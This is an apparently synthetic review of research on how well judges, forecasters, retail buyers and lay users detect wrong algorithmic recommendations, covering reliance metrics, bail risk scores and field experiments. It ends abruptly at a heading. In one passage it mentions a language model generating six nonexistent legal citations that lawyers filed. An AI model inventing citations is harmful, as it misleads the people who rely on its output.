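# How well untrained users and trained professionals can judge the algorithmic recommendations they act on

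## What it takes to check a recommendation

Software now recommends whether to hold a defendant before trial, how much stock to order, what a scan shows and which road to take. A recommendation is software output that proposes a particular action or answer to a person who is free to reject it. Courts, hospitals and firms often rely on that freedom as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, but it works only as well as the person can identify them. Researchers in psychology, economics and human-computer interaction have studied this ability, sometimes in trained professionals and far more often in untrained users, meaning people who act on a recommendation without professional training in its subject.

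It is far from obvious whether a trained judge or an untrained driver is better placed to catch a mistaken recommendation. A judge deciding on bail may receive a risk score with wrong advice to release the defendant. The judge could find the error in the case file, in what the lawyers say at the hearing, or in years of seeing similar defendants. A driver whose phone wrongly proposes a turn off the motorway has the view through the windscreen, some memory of the area and perhaps a road sign. Either may have private information, meaning facts about the case that the algorithm lacks, such as a threat that a witness mentions in court or a barrier across the side street. The judge has professional training, but the driver knows within the hour how long the trip took, while the judge may wait months to learn whether the defendant came back to court.

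Some mistakes are impossible to catch. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person can learn to spot, from random errors, which follow none. If all of a system's errors were random, a person would do best to follow every recommendation if the system was more accurate than they were overall, and none if it was less accurate. Checking each recommendation helps only where the errors have a pattern or the person knows something the software does not.

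### Willingness and ability

An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Both terms are applied in hindsight, so they don't indicate whether the person acted sensibly. Someone who always follows advice that is right nine times in ten will over-rely in about one case in ten, but may still have made the best choice available. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the hindsight definitions for similar reasons and propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. That standard is fairer for judging a person, though the hindsight definitions are adequate for counting errors over many cases.

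Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than the same advice would get if it came from a person. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight when told that it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

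All of these leanings concern how readily a person follows the machine, which is separate from how well they can tell right advice from wrong. A doctor with a strong aversion to algorithms may reject good and bad advice at equal rates, while a colleague who nearly always follows the software may override it only when it is wrong.

Law and policy tend to address people's willingness to question a recommendation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that focusing only on this bias could give providers a reason to design systems that lead overseers to reject too many recommendations. Warning people about automation bias can make them more reluctant to accept recommendations without making them better at telling good ones from bad.

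Researchers also cannot learn much about either quality by asking people how much they trust a system, because trust is an attitude that doesn't always match what people do. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a questionnaire about trust and belief correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the system's advice, so the scores explained less than a fifth of the variation in their behaviour.

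### Why the rate of agreement measures neither

How often the final decision matches the recommendation is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor measure of willingness to rely on the software, because a person working alone can reach the same answer. It is a worse measure of the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give an example with ten yes-or-no decisions and software that gets seven of them right. A person who follows seven of the ten recommendations has an agreement rate of 70%, whichever three they override. All ten final decisions are correct if the overrides fall on the three wrong recommendations, but only four are correct if they fall on three right ones. Choosing the overrides at random would give an average of 58% correct.

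Researchers can measure people's willingness to follow advice more accurately by asking for an answer before showing the advice. They can then look at the cases where the person and the software initially disagreed and calculate how often the person switched to the software's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) calls this the switch fraction. It does not separate switches to right advice from switches to wrong advice.

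Schemmer and colleagues split the count in two to make that separation:

$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switches to the right advice}}{\text{cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was first right and the advice wrong}}$$

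Each ratio runs from 0 to 1, and neither means much alone. A person who never switches scores 1 on relative self-reliance and 0 on relative AI reliance. A person who switches at random in 30% of disagreements scores about 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The two ratios add up to about 1 for anyone whose switching is unrelated to whether the advice is right, so the amount by which the sum exceeds 1 roughly indicates how well a person tells right advice from wrong.

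In the original experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice that the researchers had arranged to be wrong half the time. In the group that saw the advice without explanations, relative self-reliance (how often people kept a right answer when the advice was wrong) was 71.87%, and relative AI reliance (how often they switched from a wrong answer to right advice) was 29.59%. They therefore switched from a right answer to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched from a wrong answer to right advice. The researchers took the high self-reliance as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. This is unsurprising, since their unaided accuracy was 55.5%, a little better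 than chance.

A larger body of evidence is somewhat more favourable. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including ones on skin lesions, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. People adopted right advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases and kept a right answer against wrong advice in 80%. These rates would add up to 100% if people could not tell right advice from wrong, so the total of 114% shows some discernment, but not much. People also strongly tended to keep their first answer. Right advice contradicted them in 21% of all cases and wrong advice in 13%. These figures imply that by keeping their first answer they missed a correction in roughly 14 of every 100 cases, while they gave up a right answer because of wrong advice in fewer than 3.

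Even in studies designed to measure "appropriate reliance", a higher rate can reflect greater willingness to follow advice rather than greater ability to judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there is no sign that explanations made them better at finding errors.

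### A worked example

Calculating the two ratios requires a person's first answer, given before they see the recommendation, and outside the laboratory there often is none. A judge, for example, may see the score in the file before forming a view. Schoeffer and colleagues add that asking people for a first answer can anchor them to it. The practical alternative is to count separately how many wrong and how many right recommendations a person rejects.

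Suppose software makes recommendations in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. If everyone follows it, accuracy is 90%. A skilled checker rejects 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 45 of the 900 right ones. She makes 855 correct decisions by following right advice and 70 by overriding wrong advice, for an accuracy of 92.5%. A weak checker also rejects 45 of the right recommendations but only 20 of the wrong ones. He makes 875 correct decisions, for an accuracy of 87.5%, which is lower than if nobody had checked the software. The table adds a misdirected checker, who overrides as many recommendations as the skilled one, but most of those he overrides are right.

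| | Wrong advice rejected (of 100) | Right advice rejected (of 900) | Agreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Skilled checker | 70 | 45 | 88.5% | 92.5% |
| Weak checker | 20 | 45 | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Misdirected checker | 20 | 95 | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The skilled checker and the misdirected one differ in accuracy by ten points, but a supervisor who looked only at how often each agreed with the recommendations would see no difference between them.

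The example also shows how hard it is to improve on good software. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a checker improves accuracy only if she rejects wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects right advice. If she rejects 5% of right advice, she must catch more than 45% of the errors to improve on the software. If the same skilled checker used software that errs in 10 cases of 1,000, she would catch 7 errors but turn about 50 right decisions into wrong ones, lowering accuracy from 99% to just under 95%.

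This arithmetic assumes that rejecting wrong advice leads to the right answer and rejecting right advice leads to a wrong one. That holds when there are only two possible answers and one is correct, as in the decisions Schoeffer and colleagues analyse. It is less likely to hold for a driver choosing among five roads or a planner who can order any quantity. If only half of the skilled checker's 70 justified overrides ended in the right answer, her accuracy would be 89%, and she too would do worse than the software. But a driver who rejects the best route may lose only half a minute by taking the second best. Accuracy also counts every error as equally bad, which is wrong for bail decisions.

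Signal detection theory, a model of how people pick out a signal from noise, puts willingness and ability on separate scales. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use its standard formulas:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

*H* is the share of true signals that a person detects, *F* is the share of non-signals that the person wrongly reports as signals, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the person tells signal from noise, and the criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the person demands before reporting a signal. If the signal is wrong advice, the skilled checker (*H* = 0.70, *F* = 0.05) has a *d′* of about 2.2 and the weak checker (*H* = 0.20, *F* = 0.05) about 0.8. Under the model's usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread, the skilled checker could reach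 almost 94% by being a little less willing to override. The weak checker does best by hardly ever overriding, which only brings him back to 90%, so changing his willingness to follow advice can undo the harm he does but can't make his checking useful.

### What "training" consists of

People who expect professionals to be better checkers are usually thinking of their training, a word that covers at least three things. The first is knowledge of the subject, such as criminal law and defendants' behaviour, anatomy, or the streets of a town. The second is knowledge of the tool, including what data it uses, how often it errs, in what kinds of case, and which facts it isn't given. The third is working conditions, which depend more on the job than on the person. They include time to look at the case, records to compare the advice with, feedback on how earlier decisions turned out, and accountability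 for the result.

A professional who knows the subject may still fail to check a recommendation properly. Ibrahim and colleagues note that skilled professionals over-rely on plausible output when they lack the time or resources to examine it, or have had little education about where such systems err. They give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six nonexistent cases generated by a language model. Lawyers know what citations are for and how to look them up, so the cause was probably not ignorance of the subject. A commuter may know nothing about traffic modelling but have learned from daily use that the app underestimates the delay at one junction. People can learn the pattern in a tool's errors only if they hear how decisions turned out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) notes that adding a human to an automated process does not in itself improve outcomes,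 often because the organisation has implemented the oversight badly or the human lacks control over the system.

Benk and Miller offer limited evidence on what subject knowledge does by itself. They had 290 British adults judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with simulated AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Participants who knew more about the task were better at distinguishing sets that contained the theme from sets that didn't. Recommendations made people require less evidence before saying yes, and task knowledge had no effect on that threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices, but a word puzzle given to lay participants is weak support for a claim about experts.

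There is little evidence to settle such questions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers, many on tasks unrelated to what the participants knew. Studies of professionals mostly involve different decisions, software and error rates. If radiologists reading scans judge recommendations better or worse than shoppers choosing products, the difference could come from the people, the task, the tool or the hours they work. To isolate the effect of professional training, researchers have to give trained and untrained people the same cases with the same wrong advice, and few have done so.

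## Judges setting bail with a risk score

Bail hearings are a good place to study how professionals handle recommendations. Within days of an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, often after a hearing of less than five minutes. The judge mainly weighs the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and court records later show whether released defendants did either. Many courts now give the judge a risk score.

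### What goes into the score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is among the best known of these tools. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that more than 40 counties use it. Its nine inputs cover the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. The weights come from regressions on about 750,000 past observations and are rounded to whole numbers, so a clerk could calculate a score on paper.

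The points produce two six-level scores, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A fixed formula, called the decision-making framework, combines these with other information, such as a county's resources, into a single recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the recommendation is either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go home without depositing any money.

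The recommendation depends on both the score, which is a prediction, and a policy about how much risk to tolerate. Two counties with different policies could therefore agree on a defendant's chance of rearrest and still recommend different things.

The predictions are only moderately good. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, whose "area under the curve" ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to offend has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A judge who knows something useful therefore has many errors to catch, unlike the checker in the earlier example, whose software was right 99% of the time.

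Judges know things that the PSA leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo. A judge may also read a description of the alleged offence. But the judge also sees the defendant's manner and clothes, and may be tired by the end of a long list of cases, and none of these is likely to be a good guide to risk. The extra information therefore helps only judges who can tell which parts of it are relevant to risk.

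### The selective labels problem

Researchers cannot tell from court records whether a judge was right to detain someone, because the records show misconduct only among defendants who were released, not what detained defendants would have done if released. This difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, also makes the algorithm's mistakes hard to detect. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the recommendation was right.

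Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants who have the same score, and 12 of the 80 miss court or face a new arrest. The misconduct rate among those released is 15%. If the judge had released all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 20 had missed court or been arrested, to 32%, if all of them had. The 20 might not have behaved like the 80, because the judge may have detained them over a threat or some other fact missing from the data.

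In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. When they assumed the best and worst possible values for the missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the way the court assigns judges. The court runs day and night, and the judge a defendant gets depends on the shift, so the assignment is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Some judges release just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. From this they estimated that 14.7% of defendants would miss court or be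 arrested again if everyone were released. They repeated the exercise for defendants below each of a series of risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate.

The Dane County researchers got round the problem by randomising whether the judge saw the PSA's output. Consider the defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of them gets either a signature bond, which the records show to be correct, or unnecessary cash bail, which the records can't reveal as a mistake. Random assignment makes the share of such defendants the same, on average, with and without the PSA. If judges who see the PSA give correct signature bonds to two more defendants in every hundred, they must also be imposing two fewer unnecessary cash bails. In symbols, with *FP* for the share of all cases that end in unnecessary cash bail and *TN* for the share that end in a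 correct signature bond:

$$FP_{\text{with PSA}} - FP_{\text{without}} = -\,(TN_{\text{with PSA}} - TN_{\text{without}})$$

This shows how much the number of errors changed, but not how many errors there were. It also doesn't show how the PSA would do on its own, because no group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits for that comparison.

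### Sixty-two judges and a local algorithm

The mid-Atlantic city uses its own tool, which is similar to the PSA. It adds up points for age, criminal history and current charges, and converts them into scores from 1 to 6. A score of 6 for new crime leads to a recommendation to detain. About 16% of the 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 that Angelova and colleagues examined received this recommendation. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

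Some of those overrides may only show that a judge is stricter or more lenient than the people who designed the tool. To separate this from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If judge *j* releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with the 80% who have the lowest risk scores:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same number. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but uses a different cutoff for release has a difference of zero. A positive difference means the judge chose the wrong people to release.

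The difference averaged 2.4 percentage points, which raised misconduct by about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, although the standard error on that figure is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be below half. The defendants the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. This suggests that the judges tended to detain the safer defendants, but the evidence is weak because the 1.2-point gap is barely larger than the estimate's standard error.

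The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. When Angelova and colleagues extended their lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse. Because judges might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, the researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, and found that 91% did worse. A more sophisticated machine-learning model did better than 95% of the judges.

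The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This is unlikely to be luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. Years of experience, a law degree, a past job as a prosecutor, gender, race and political affiliation did not predict which judges did better. The only statistically significant link was with police work, as former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. With 62 judges, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of experience, but it found no evidence that judges learn the skill on the job.

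The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, like the skilled and misdirected checkers in the worked example above. The two groups also treated the facts that the algorithm uses in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models' decisions would have led to almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else the judges were responding to improved one group's decisions and worsened the other's.

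Several findings suggest why the weaker judges did worse. They were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither strongly predicts misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or whose files listed an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community, though both predict misconduct. After someone whose case they had handled was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

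Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to impose money bail. The better judges said they gave less weight to demographic facts, mainly race, and more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

Private information is therefore a plausible but incomplete explanation of the difference. The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's. Judges' predictable use of all the information the researchers could code from the case reports accounts for only about 1 point of that gap, and for almost none of the better judges' 1.5-point advantage. This is puzzling, because judges in this court usually decide from the report before the hearing starts. The better judges may be combining facts in ways that a model of their average habits misses.

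These judges may also do better partly because of the conditions they set for release. They were more likely to order supervision, drug and alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. If those measures prevent misconduct, some of the advantage credited to better judgment about whom to release would be due to the conditions instead.

### The Dane County trial

The mid-Atlantic study compares the decisions of judges who have a score with the score itself, so it can't show whether having the score makes their decisions better or worse. The Dane County trial, the first randomised field trial of the PSA, was designed to answer that. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, around 40% of those enrolled, and present the results as interim.

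When the judge hadn't seen the PSA's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. When the two disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher.

Showing the judge the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to the share of wrong decisions, whether researchers counted unnecessary cash bail, signature bonds followed by a new arrest, or both. The same was true for men and women separately, and for white and non-white defendants separately. The researchers also found that showing the PSA did not make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to override.

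The trial shows that giving the judge the PSA did little good, but it can't show how well the judge would separate good recommendations from bad ones if the judge paid more attention to them. The PSA changed only about six decisions in a hundred, unless many changes towards the recommendation were cancelled out by changes away from it. Even if all six had been improvements, errors would have fallen by only about six percentage points.

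The PSA on its own would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. Across all defendants, the calculated limits on total errors were too wide to show whether the PSA or the judge made more, but for non-white defendants the PSA clearly made more. The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge does better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio the data favour neither, and they did not favour the PSA at any weighting the researchers tried.

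The study also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model, by giving it the PSA's inputs and asking for a decision in each case. It too was harsher than the judge, and would have imposed many more unnecessary cash bails. A newer model might do better, though it would have the same short list of facts.

### How both results can hold

The algorithm did better than nine in ten judges in a mid-Atlantic city, but the judge did better than the algorithm in one county. The tools differed as well as the places, and a judge who does worse than one tool may well do better than another. The mid-Atlantic tool was built and tested on the city's own defendants and revised several times, while the PSA is a general instrument that the county combined with its own decision-making framework.

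The two studies also use different benchmarks. Angelova and colleagues asked whether the algorithm ranks defendants better than the judge does, and set its threshold to match the judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as the county issues it, with the county's threshold. An algorithm can do better than the judge on the first benchmark and worse on the second. In the invented figures below, 20 of 100 defendants would offend if released, and "detained" stands for the stricter decision in either study.

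| | Released | Released and offend | Detained needlessly | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 80 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Algorithm at its own, stricter threshold | 60 | 7 | 27 | 34 |

The algorithm ranks the defendants in the same order in both of its rows, but it makes fewer errors than the judge when it releases 80 people and more when it releases 60. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate hardly affects the comparison, because the tool recommended release in about 84% of cases and the judges released 83%. In Dane County, the recommendations were noticeably stricter than the judge's decisions.

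An overly strict threshold probably doesn't fully explain the PSA's poor performance. If strictness were its only fault, the PSA should also have missed fewer people who were later rearrested, as in the bottom row of the table. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear difference there, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

Each study's benchmark determines how it counts errors. When the number of releases is fixed, releasing a safe defendant in place of one who would offend prevents both an offense and a needless detention, so counting misconduct is enough. When the number can vary, someone has to decide how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime. The outcomes also differ, since the Dane County figures concern new crimes, while the main mid-Atlantic figures combine new arrests with missed court dates.

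Finally, an average can hide variation among judges like that found by Angelova and colleagues. The Dane County results are broken down by type of defendant, not by judge. A court whose judges resembled the better-performing tenth in the mid-Atlantic city would probably beat a mediocre tool.

Research from New York City gives some support to each side. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who also used the random assignment of defendants to lenient and strict judges. An algorithm they trained could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges released defendants whose predicted risk was 75% nearly as often as those whose risk was 48%, and they put too much weight on the current charge. But when Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about judges' aims,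 he concluded that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because the 20% is a minimum, it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, but it shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

### Why judges follow or override

There is good evidence that judges have reasons to follow a recommendation other than believing it, so their overrides do not reliably show what they believe.

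Albright studied a policy change that Kentucky made in June 2011. Judges already had access to each defendant's predicted risk, and the new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail when that risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same, so judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. Yet lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones.

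Some of that rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored the predictions, because the policy also required them to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases, and put the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though any judge could see that they were low-risk.

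Her explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability. If the official policy recommended releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, some of the blame falls on the policy. The results are consistent with this but don't rule out every other way an official recommendation might sway a judge.

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. Some said they relied on the score when they had no time to read the file, even if they doubted its accuracy. One admitted citing it to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. Several feared that a defendant they released would commit a new crime and end up in the newspaper. Nobody holds a judge to account for detaining someone who would have been harmless. This pressure gives judges a reason to override recommendations to release and little reason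 to override recommendations to detain, regardless of which recommendations are wrong.

Esthappan also heard about overrides that look like real attempts to check the score. One judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score rested on a long criminal record. The same judge detained a defendant with a low score who had been caught with a high-capacity magazine, which her court's tool did not consider. In both cases she used information in a way the tool could not, but without outcomes to compare, we can't tell whether her decisions were improvements. Kleinberg's finding that judges give too much weight to the current charge is a reason to doubt the second decision.

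Judges in New York City often override the risk tool's recommendations, usually with harsher decisions. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* reports an analysis of 251,917 arraignments between 2021 and 2023 by the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research centre at John Jay College. The tool recommended unconditional release in 88% of them. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felonies and 30% of violent felonies. For nonviolent felonies, the rate ranged from about 40% in three boroughs to 72% in the Bronx. This difference is more likely to reflect local habits than the defendants' chances of returning to court.

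The New York tool predicts only whether people will return to court, so a judge who overrides it for someone charged with a violent felony may accept the prediction but be worried about something else. Other overrides look like mistakes of double counting. Judges often departed from the recommendation when a defendant had unstable housing or earlier warrants, but the tool had already counted these factors, and a judge who adds them again gives them too much weight.

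Judges don't seem to defer blindly to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence of over-reliance in the field studies they review, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. But the label on a recommendation does influence judges somewhat. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice switched from release to detain. In a national survey of judges that Esthappan cites, 63% said they always or often agreed with the scores, while 79% said they always or often decided in line with them, so some judges seem to regularly follow scores they don't agree with.

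### Untrained people predicting reoffending

Untrained users have faced a simpler version of the judge's task in several online experiments. Researchers typically give crowd workers a short description of a real defendant, including age and criminal history, and ask whether that person went on to offend. They compare the answers with predictions from a statistical model or from COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use.

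Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results as mixed. Lay people did relatively well against COMPAS in a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, but they learned immediately whether each prediction was right, feedback that no court provides. Human accuracy was considerably worse in later studies without immediate feedback, by Biswas and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues.

Those experiments tested unaided prediction, but others showed people the algorithm's advice. Green and Chen found in 2019 that the advice made lay participants' predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's, so participants would have done better by copying the algorithm. Their use of the advice also affected black and white defendants differently when the algorithm rated those defendants as high-risk.

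Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, also in 2019, found that participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. That rate is fairly typical, since the figures from Berger and colleagues' ten datasets imply just under 10%. It doesn't show whether the predictions participants changed were the wrong ones.

Judges and crowd workers both usually do worse than the algorithm they are given, but this doesn't show that they are equally poor at checking it. Crowd workers see a tidy list of relevant facts, nearly all of which the algorithm also has, so they have little private information to contribute and little noise to distract them, while judges have both. Crowd workers also lose at most a small bonus for a wrong answer, whereas a judge may lose an election. The outcomes differ too, since the lay experiments score each prediction as right or wrong and the mid-Atlantic study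 scores the judge's choice of whom to release. None of these studies gave judges and lay people the same cases, so they can't measure how much legal training adds.

Lay people did best when they found out at once whether they were right, which may help explain why long service on the bench seems to add so little. Bail judges get slow feedback at best, and none about the people they detain. Even the violent cases that made the weaker mid-Atlantic judges harsher were poor feedback on their own decisions, because the judge who handled the new arrest was generally not the one who had released the defendant.

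## Forecasters, planners and retail managers

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave professionals and untrained users the same questions and advice, a comparison missing from the research on bail. Their fourth experiment involved 70 American national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors, and 301 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants answered four questions, saw advice on each, and could then change their answers. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but the numbers were identical.

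| Question | Advice | What happened | Error of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the person in this photograph weigh? | 163 pounds | 164 pounds | 1 pound |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016? | 20% likely | No, it sold 76,230 | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016? | 12% likely | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
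| Will the United Kingdom invoke Article 50, the formal step towards leaving the EU, before July 2017? | 54% likely | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

The errors in the last three rows are Brier scores, which run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome.

Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

$$\text{Weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

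If someone first guesses 183 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 178, they have moved 5 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 25%. The weight is 0% if they ignore the advice and 100% if they copy it.

The untrained users gave the advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than from people. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the roughly 30% that people usually give to advice in such experiments. The two groups were about equally accurate under the "people" label, but the untrained users were more accurate than the professionals under the "algorithm" label.

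Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by holding on to their first answers. For the forecasts, the advice was the average from a tournament with thousands of entrants. Averaging many forecasts partly cancels out individual errors, so most people working alone should become more accurate by moving towards the average. The untrained users moved further towards it than the professionals did, and their accuracy improved more as a result.

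This explanation is plausible, but the advice on the sanctions question was badly wrong, and anyone who started above 12% was right to ignore it. Across the three forecasts, the advice had an average Brier score of 0.68, whereas answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.5. The untrained users' advantage therefore probably came from the Tesla and Article 50 questions. Weight on advice is also low whether the advice someone ignores is good or bad. The experiment is good evidence that these professionals were less willing to take advice, but three forecasts are too few to show whether they were worse at judging it. The groups also differed in more than their work, since the professionals were older on average and 67 of the 70 were men.

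The participants also had no experience with the algorithm and, as far as anyone knows, no private information about the questions, whereas retail planners and managers often have both.

### A car-parts retailer tests its buyers' overrides

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied an American chain of car parts shops whose head-office buyers choose the parts for each store. Such shops need accurate forecasts because their stock turns over only about once a year and a customer whose car won't start will not wait for a back order. The company had built a tool that uses local car registrations, weather and sales histories to forecast demand for each part at each store, and flags poor sellers for removal. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the buyers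 rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations and kept the parts on the shelves.

The retailer wanted to know whether the buyers overrode the tool out of pride or because they had information it lacked. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, it followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. It could therefore compare the results of keeping a flagged part with the results of removing it, whereas a court never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

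The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall. They raised profit by more than 23% on products new to the market but reduced it on mature and declining products, which make up the vast majority of car parts.

Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that buyers have private information about new parts. A new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle the repairs and buy the parts from the original manufacturers, some of which also supply the retailer. Those suppliers know which parts are selling, and the researchers' interviews indicated that buyers constantly talk to them about it. A supplier's sales figures bear directly on what the tool predicts, unlike much of what a judge sees in court. For an old part, the tool already has years of sales data, so a buyer's contacts can add little.

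Every override in this experiment kept a part that the tool had recommended removing. The results therefore do not show whether buyers could spot poorly selling parts that the tool had failed to flag.

### Raising and lowering a forecast

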